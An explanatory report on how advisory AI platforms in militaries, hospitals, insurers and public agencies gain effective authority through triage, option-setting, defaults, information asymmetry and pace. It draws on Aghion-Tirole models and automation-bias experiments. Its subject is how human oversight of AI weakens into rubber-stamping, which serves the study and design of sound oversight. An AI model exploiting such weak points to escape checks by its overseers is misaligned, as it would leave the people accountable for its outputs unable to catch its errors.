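# Can advisory AI platforms limit what machines do in high-stakes institutions?

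## What does it mean for an AI platform to direct work without having command?

Armies, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use AI platforms to sort cases, propose actions and assign tasks to people or other software. These institutions tend to say that the system only advises and an accountable person decides. Policy relies on that assurance. For example, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons covers weapon systems but not software that recommends targets to a commander. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the light scrutiny of such software to a presumption that it preserves human judgment because it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. They think this presumption is wrong because the software structures the choice before any human reaches it.

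An orchestration platform is software that gathers data, ranks or routes cases, proposes actions and passes tasks to people, models or machines. It can also be an advisory system, which is one whose output has no effect under the rules until an authorised person or body adopts it. Triage means sorting cases by urgency or risk, which determines which cases receive human attention and when.

The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines intelligence and shows analysts candidate targets. nH Predict, a tool that American insurers have used, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a research system, chooses which question to ask or which test to order next in a diagnostic case. None of them is authorized to order a strike, refuse a claim or treat a patient.

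### What a platform can automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. Engineers had long described automation as a single scale from fully manual to fully automatic, on which any increase in the machine's role reduced the human's.

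Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example that fits the scheme well. Analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. Its software agents combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts (gathering), then produce a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target (analysing). An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions (most of choosing). When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already nearby. The system produces an option with a larger blast radius and revises the estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added harm.

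In that example the machine does nearly all of the first two functions, a large part of the third and none of the fourth, since it cannot fire anything. An organisation chart would accurately show it as an adviser. Yet everything the commander knows about the target, including the reasons for caution, has come through the software. A system can be highly automated and have no power to act, so the fact that it "only advises" is a poor guide to how much of the work people still do.

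### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually express the assurance in terms of a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the standard definitions for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop is supervised by an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. A later term, "over the loop", describes a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), control in the loop is the strongest and slowest kind and turns into rubber-stamping when cases arrive fast, while control over the loop can handle many cases but reveals harm to individuals late.

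The loop metaphor came from robotics, where the loop was an actual circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a sensor and a motor form a circuit and a longer circuit runs to a human operator. A decision about parole or a medical claim has no such circuit, and the paper concludes that loops of any kind are a poor metaphor for decision systems.

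DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, reaches a similar verdict in *The End of the Loop*. The first objection is that nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. The second, more damaging objection is that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. The Army's C-RAM system detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that one former operator described the job as just pressing a button. On the bare definition, that operator is in the loop, and so is one who has fallen asleep.

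Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clarify the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" by asking what causes the output. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the output arrives by default and they can prevent or change it. Levels five and six of a scale used by Parasuraman and colleagues differ in this way. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the levels are adjacent, if the human does nothing, the computer acts at level six but not at level five.

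An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person permits it. This is the clearest version of the vocabulary, and the sections that follow use it. It does not resolve DiNapoli's second objection, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop by definition but may not be overseeing anything. A well-prepared person who can veto actions may protect people better than a bored person who must approve each one.

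### The right to decide and control over what is decided

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which this report calls effective authority. They explained that one person can hold the first while another holds the second because the two have different information.

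In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior's inquiries succeed with probability *E*, the subordinate's with probability *e*. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate says. A superior who has not learned them accepts the subordinate's proposal, since his interests overlap with hers at least a little and a blind guess could turn out much worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

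(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If the superior learns the facts in one case out of ten and the subordinate in nine out of ten, the subordinate's choice prevails in 81 cases out of 100, even though the superior keeps the right to overrule him. Overload and urgency raise this figure because both lower *E*, the superior's chance of learning the facts.

Much of the model concerns why a subordinate works harder when he expects fewer reversals, which does not apply to a ranking algorithm. But the model's account of rubber-stamping does carry over to machines. The superior accepts the proposal because that is her best move given what she knows, not because she is lazy or careless. Telling her to take her responsibility more seriously would change nothing unless it also raised *E*.

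Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that delegation and organisational rules can lend authority to a machine's output even though the machine does not understand its role.

People also trust machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias means following wrong machine advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or better than one's own judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines head scans for bleeding and highlights suspect regions. A radiologist who accepts a highlighted bleed that is not there commits an error of commission. One who misses a real bleed because the software highlighted nothing commits an error of omission. One who dismisses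 a correct highlight because they trust their first impression of the scan shows algorithm aversion.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that keeping the final say does not protect people from automation bias. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to focus their attention elsewhere, and they grow careless after a long run without trouble. This makes the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that people reject or change, easy to misread. A rate of one per cent could come from an excellent machine or from a reviewer who has stopped checking.

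### Two questions and a test

Talk of "limiting the machines" runs together two questions. Do people limit the platform? And does the platform limit the machines below it?

A platform can direct work without having command because it can advise the people above it while assigning tasks to the software beneath it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of system that people call human-in-the-loop. In one, a human makes the decision and AI supplies analysis. In the other, AI agents drive the decisions and carry them out, and a human steps in at selected points. According to the paper, authority starts to move towards the agents once they can execute actions on their own.

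Project Convergence, a US military demonstration in 2020, shows why the second question needs separate treatment. As DiNapoli describes it, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from many sources, a program called Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and a third system, FIRESTORM, matched the targets with weapons. If an attentive officer is at the end of that chain, the first question may have a good answer, but we still don't know whether FIRESTORM could have blocked a bad set of coordinates from Prometheus. To block them, the chain needs an enforcement point, a component that an action must pass through and that can stop it. A platform barely restrains programs if it only sends them instructions and they have their own access to the controls.

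The answers can also conflict. If a platform strictly controls every machine beneath it but nobody effectively controls the platform, machine authority is concentrated in the platform itself.

Both questions are best tested on cases in which the machine is wrong, because when it is right, an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one produce the same result. The test for any arrangement is whether someone would have the information, time, competence and incentive to notice a wrong recommendation, and whether refusing it would stop the action. A limit is meaningful if it changes or stops the action in such cases.

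Most of the test restates conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes staying attentive through a dull shift) and intentions that fit the role. The requirement of causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Power and knowledge both depend on having enough time, so an override available for only a split second hardly counts. Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes the other conditions more likely to be met, not as a separate condition, but the test includes it because it is easier to check than a state of mind.

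Incentive is the condition institutions most easily forget. An overseer who must file a report after every override, and expects to struggle to explain it, may let a doubtful output stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore says that overriding should not harm an overseer's career where managers measure throughput. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, illustrate the last clause of the test with a medical example. If a physician disputes the machine's diagnosis, the system must allow a correction, and the correction must take effect. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements that fail this clause as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

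People disagree about whether refusal must be possible at the moment of action. DiNapoli compares four definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Three of them, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross, require an ability to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead requires informed decisions, proper testing and trained operators. DiNapoli agrees with the fourth that an ability to intervene is not required, because at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons with some autonomy. DiNapoli proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes.

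No driver can veto emergency braking in time, but Baum and Laux point out that a person can adjust its trigger distance beforehand and revise the setting with experience. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision-support software. Such an advance limit can count as a refusal under the test, provided it actually binds when the machine errs. But it catches only the kinds of error somebody thought of, while a person on the spot can catch the others if there is time to look.

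People also need a reason to look at a case before they can overrule a machine's advice on it, and triage can take that reason away. Suppose head-scan software gives a low score to a scan that shows a real bleed, and the hospital reads scans in order of score. The radiologist is competent, conscientious and free to overrule the software, but the scan is at the bottom of the queue, so for the next few hours nobody sees a recommendation they could refuse.

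## How can a system with no right to decide settle the decision?

In the head-scan example, nobody overruled the radiologist, but she lost the decision because software had put the scan at the bottom of the queue. An advisory system can gain effective authority in five ways: choosing which cases people see, as happened here, choosing which options they are offered, setting what happens if nobody acts, holding more information than the reviewer, and setting the pace. Any of these can happen even when the software works properly, officials are careful, and the institution follows its own rules.

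### Cases, options and defaults

Suppose a city's fire inspectorate uses software to score 2,000 buildings for risk. Inspectors visit every building that scores above 0.7, which gives them 100 visits a month. To reduce the backlog, a contractor raises the threshold to 0.8, and the list shrinks to 40. Sixty buildings lose their inspection, including one with a chained fire exit. No inspector decided to skip that building, and any inspector is still allowed to visit it, but none has a reason to think of it.

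Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, argues that such a threshold can change who decides in practice without any change to the organisation chart. (Jev is a commercial model whose scores and classifications let other software act alone or call for a human.) Hill also sees a benefit in automated scoring, because a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions can score all of them, and people may then see problems that sampling would have missed. Both effects could occur in the same inspectorate. Which effect is larger depends on what the score misses, and inspectors will rarely discover this if they visit only high-scoring buildings.

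Software can also narrow a decision after a case has reached a human reviewer. Suppose a hospital's discharge program offers a coordinator three plans for an elderly patient: either of two nursing homes, or home with daily visits. She compares them carefully, rejects both nursing homes and sends the patient home. Two more nights on the ward would have been better, but the program has no code for that option. An auditor would see that she reviewed the case carefully and turned down two of the three proposals.

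*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* traces the influence further back, to the point where need is translated into a predicted cost or merit into a score. A coordinator who objected to that translation could not express her objection by picking a different plan. A competing adviser is one remedy for one-sided advice. According to *Behavioural feasible set*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that competition between advocates restrains selective reporting because the losing side can appeal. An institution with a single platform lacks this check unless someone adds a competitor.

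Defaults work differently because they determine what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a pension office's software flags suspected overpayments and suspends each payment after 14 days unless a caseworker objects. If a caseworker takes three weeks' leave and nobody covers for her, every payment flagged in her first week away stops. If payments instead continued until she confirmed a suspension, her absence would stop none. Her legal powers and the software's predictions are the same under both rules.

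The default matters even when the caseworker is at her desk and knows the machine is wrong. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which a subordinate can start work without approval and the superior can stop it later, but at some loss. The superior intervenes only if letting the work continue would cause a greater loss. If lifting a suspension takes three hours of paperwork, the caseworker may knowingly let a small error stand. With an approval gate, she could have prevented the error by withholding approval.

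The machine need not always wait. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots are told to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from US aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. For the pension office, the comparison favours waiting, because the office can usually recover an overpayment, but a pensioner evicted for missing the rent may never get the flat back.

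### Knowing more than the reviewer

Software in an electricity control room recommends that an engineer disconnect a transmission line. It has compared 40,000 sensor readings, but she sees only a one-line summary and a confidence level of 92 per cent. She suspects a faulty sensor, but checking would take an hour, so she disconnects the line. Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a sensible person might do this, and why she would be even less likely to check if the software improved.

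The supervisor's chance of learning the facts, *E*, has so far been a given number in the formula for effective authority, (1 − *E*) × *e*. In the full model she chooses it, because checking takes time and effort. Let *a* be the probability that the adviser's choice also suits the supervisor. A suitable choice is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one 0. The burden of checking, *g*(*E*), rises more and more steeply as *E* increases.

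With probability *E* the supervisor is informed, picks the best option and receives 1. Otherwise she accepts whatever the adviser proposes. The adviser has an informed proposal with probability *e*, and it suits her with probability *a*. She therefore maximises

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *g*(*E*).

Each small increase in *E* adds to the first term but reduces the second at the rate *ea*, so extra checking is worth 1 − *ea*. She checks up to the point where the cost of a little more checking equals that value:

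*g*′(*E*) = 1 − *ea*.

The right-hand side shrinks as *e* or *a* rises. Better advice therefore makes less checking rational.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so applying their model to machines extends it. Their *a* measures how far two people's interests overlap. Software has no career to advance, so here *a* stands for the chance that its proposal is right for the institution. The supervisor's calculation stays the same because it depends on how often an unexamined proposal turns out well.

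For a worked example, suppose that the software always has a proposal, so *e* = 1, and that checking costs *E*²/2. Then *g*′(*E*) = *E*, and the supervisor chooses *E* = 1 − *a*. (The original model requires a cost curve that makes complete certainty prohibitively expensive. This simpler curve is harmless here because *E* stays below 1.)

| Proposals that are right (*a*) | Proposals checked (*E*) | Effective authority of the software | Wrong and unexamined | Wrong and overruled |
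|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 16% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 4.75% | 0.25% |

For ordinary errors, the supervisor benefits from more accurate software. As its accuracy rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the share of all choices that are wrong and unexamined falls from 25 to 4.75 per cent, and she spends much less effort. But her chance of catching a given mistake is *E*, which has fallen from one in two to one in twenty. She now overrules only one proposal in 400, although one in twenty is wrong. She therefore limits the machine far less when it is wrong.

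The bargain can be a bad one when a few mistakes do most of the harm. Suppose that ten of 10,000 proposals would cause a disaster, and that the better software makes fewer common errors but still proposes all ten. The supervisor cannot tell which proposals are dangerous until she checks them. With the worse software, she checks half of the proposals, so about 2,500 wrong choices get through, including five disasters. With the better software, she checks far fewer, and only 475 wrong choices get through, but nine or ten of them are disasters. Total errors fall by about four fifths, but disasters nearly double.

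A supervisor who took the losses from disasters into account would check more. Suppose a wrong choice causes a loss of *L* instead of being worth nothing. With *e* = 1, the condition becomes *g*′(*E*) = (1 − *a*)(1 + *L*). If the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the average wrong choice loses nine times what a right one gains, she should again check half of the proposals. If it loses more than nineteen times as much, she should check them all.

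Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this limit in a footnote. Their supervisor rubber-stamps the adviser's proposals because, in the basic model, even an unsuitable project from the adviser leaves her no worse off than no project. If a harmful project is possible and the adviser can supply verifiable evidence, she can withhold approval until the evidence rules out harm. In practice, the reviewer may not bear the loss from a harmful project herself, and she can learn little about how large that loss could be from thousands of uneventful approvals.

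*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation with an AI that sometimes identifies the best choice and an employee who decides how hard to investigate. The employee investigates less as the AI improves, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving her the final decision helps only to the extent that she would dislike the AI's choice.

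Suppose an AI finds the best choice 90 per cent of the time, and an employee gets half as much from its choice as from her own favourite. With the same quadratic cost of effort, she learns the facts with probability 0.55 if she has the final say and 0.10 if the AI has it. If she is equally happy with either choice, the probability is 0.10 whoever has the final say, so her right to decide adds no effort.

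Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, because the employee will then work harder. This theoretical result assumes that people are rational, but people in experiments have shown both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

### Setting the pace

An ambulance service uses software that proposes moving vehicles between stations. Each proposal expires after 40 seconds because the vehicles keep moving, but calling the crew to check takes three minutes. The dispatcher can accept a proposal or let it lapse, but she has no time to find out which she should do.

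Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that military operators face the same pressure. Operators keep the authority to decide, but the pace and complexity of operations leave them less time to think. The essay discusses how command is changing and reports no measurements.

Aghion and Tirole derive a similar effect mathematically. In their model, a superior can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and she loses more of its benefit the longer she delays. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less thoroughly she should investigate. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she does best to approve the proposal without investigating. They compare her to an outside examiner who gets involved only once a thesis is finished and usually has to accept it.

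A large number of proposals can have the same effect even when none of them is urgent. Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Together they can make 200 checks a day, which covers 20 per cent of the proposals if the software produces 1,000 a day and 4 per cent if it produces 5,000.

Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is wrong, that the reviewers choose cases at random and that a check always reveals the fault. Out of 1,000 proposals, ten are wrong, and on average the reviewers find two and miss eight. Out of 5,000, fifty are wrong, and the reviewers still find two on average but miss 48. The institution would need 125 reviewers to check every proposal properly. If it kept five and required them to approve all 5,000 individually, each proposal would get 29 seconds.

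More advice and better advice both lead a supervisor to check less, but more advice is worse for her. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who must divide her attention among several subordinates. In the worked example, if she supervises five streams of proposals that are right half the time, *E*, the chance that she checks a given proposal, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The share of choices that are both wrong and unchecked then rises from 25 to 45 per cent, with no gain in accuracy to compensate.

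They also find that a firm can benefit from overloading its managers, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. Software doesn't need this encouragement, so overloading the people who review it saves on salaries but doesn't bring the benefit that justified overload in the original model.

Management theorists call the number of subordinates one person can supervise the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to the number of AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. That number depends on how reliable the agents and overseers are and on how much the organisation values performance over cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification effort as the factor that determines whether AI genuinely augments human work.

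An institution might make better use of its reviewers' time by letting the software select the 200 proposals they check. That can work well if the software identifies its own doubtful cases, but it means that the reviewers, like the fire inspectors, never see what the score has missed.

An institution could also have other models check the rest, but these checks may add less than their number suggests. Hill cites a test by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading language models acted as judges. Because their errors were correlated, the nine together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. That ratio applies only to the models and tasks in the test.

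### Losing the skill to step in

The time budget was based on the assumption that a check always reveals the fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this may become less true as automation works better. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and a human took over when something went wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice tends to overshoot and make it swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may handle the controls like a novice. Yet the operator usually has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

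The operator also needs to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for this. An operator who must suddenly take over from the computer doesn't have that time to prepare.

Constant watching is not a realistic substitute, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, though someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

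Bainbridge had a more basic objection to human monitoring, which was that the monitor has "an impossible task". An institution installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, then asks a person to confirm that the computer is deciding correctly. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the institution bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a weak check on it.

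The loss of skill can also lead to further loss. In the worked example, a less skilled supervisor finds that checking takes more effort, so she checks less and gets less practice. If the effort doubles while the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the share of proposals she checks falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

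Recent evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software before and after it came into routine use. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez treats this drop as a signal that needs further testing, since a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

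A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The share of colonoscopies in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start.

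The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, though the two studies used different measures. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software.

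That would be good news for doctors whose software breaks down for a few months. It would help less with oversight, because the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes are usually the ones who use it every day, as the Polish doctors did. Neither comparison shows how often doctors using the software found a polyp it had missed.

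## Do people follow machine advice too much or too little?

Researchers can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes only if they know where the mistakes are. In ordinary work nobody knows this at the time, so experimenters give people a machine that fails on chosen cases and count how many people notice.

### Planted errors

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) set the pattern for later studies with a simulated flight task, which Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the computer could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the computer failed to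 announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

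They did this even though they thought the computer sometimes made mistakes. On average they guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who agreed that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Psychologists call this off-loading diffusion of responsibility, in which each participant feels less responsible when several people or systems share a task.

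Yet the students with the computer did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. On the 88 events where the computer was right, they got 83 correct and the unaided students got 72. A student who always followed the computer would have scored 88, so the students who could overrule it gained less than one event in 100. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events where the computer failed, but made about five mistakes where it was right.

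Professional pilots have also acted on false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

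*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later randomised trial that applied the method to 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

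Assessors who did not know which advice each doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with the flawed set of advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with sound advice had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with the flawed set.

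These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, doctors who got bad advice made the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for doctors who got good advice on the same cases. So doctors were often right despite bad advice, but far less often than a hospital would want.

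It is harder to say how much of that drop is automation bias, because no group in the Pakistani trial worked without AI. Some of the drop may have occurred because doctors didn't get good advice, rather than because they followed bad advice. Suppose doctors on their own would get 75 per cent of such cases right and good advice raises this to 90. Doctors who ignored every planted error would still score 15 points lower on the flawed cases. Skitka and her colleagues could rule out this explanation for errors of omission because half of their students had no computer.

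### How the denominator changes the answer

One way round this problem is to ask people for their own answer before they see the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

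On the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. On these figures, people seem reluctant to change their answers on the AI's advice, and cadets seem hard to mislead.

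But the first two percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates roughly doubled, to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap, so the difference between the groups looks real.

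Even the higher figures probably understate how often wrong advice changes a correct answer, because they include participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If each group did as well on the easier pictures as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

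A more serious problem with the 45 per cent figure is that it probably counts many cadets as rejecting advice when they had already given the answer the AI recommended and simply kept it. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials in the count should have included correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice. That would mean cadets refused good advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly right to begin with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

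The civilians' practice score also makes it harder to call their deference bias. They scored 52 per cent on a choice between two answers, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who can barely do the task, and who hears that the adviser has been tested extensively, has a decent reason to defer to it. Whether deference is a mistake depends on how good the person's own judgement is and what they know about the machine.

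Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no clear difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested system is generally sensible. But the researchers varied the label independently of whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not help in this experiment. In an institution, relying on the label helps only if it is accurate, and it often comes from whoever sold the system.

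Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took part three years later. The researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and practice scores, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Training remains a possible explanation, as does anything else that distinguishes West Point cadets from students elsewhere. The Pakistani doctors had training aimed at this problem, and bad advice still worsened their performance.

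The experiment did not measure errors of omission. When participants received no suggestion, they gave one answer and moved on. A cadet who resists bad suggestions might still miss a hostile aircraft that the software never flagged, just as Skitka's students missed events that the computer did not announce.

### Aversion on the battlefield

A much larger military study points towards distrust of machine advice. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting system's interface and functions. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, describes strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

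*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the study behind that finding, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars keep repeating the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI targets, mostly without testing it. As a result, the claim risks becoming conventional wisdom. Shereshevsky also acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations.

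This evidence counts against one version of the worry, that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it doesn't tell us whether they would catch a wrong target. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 65 per cent of those that software proposes. By this measure they are averse to the software, but they may still trust it too much and approve most of its mistakes.

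The result on explanations leaves a similar gap. According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced aversion and made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That is an improvement if participants became more willing to approve sound targets and no more willing to approve unsound ones. If approval rose for both, the explanations would have cured the aversion and weakened the check. (The later section on making refusal effective covers trials of explanations as a remedy.)

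Following machine advice too little is not always safer than following it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement.

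People sometimes pay little attention to machine advice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments with vision AI, software that detects objects on a screen and labels them as, say, a vehicle or a person. The AI's input made no detectable difference to what people decided. The Centre suggests that participants were confident enough in what they could see for themselves, but warns against assuming that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

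### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a faulty aid with people who had none. The Pakistani trial compared bad advice with good advice, and the Israeli study compared information from a machine with information from a human. The same person could miss what the machine misses, do worse with bad advice than with good, and prefer a human source.

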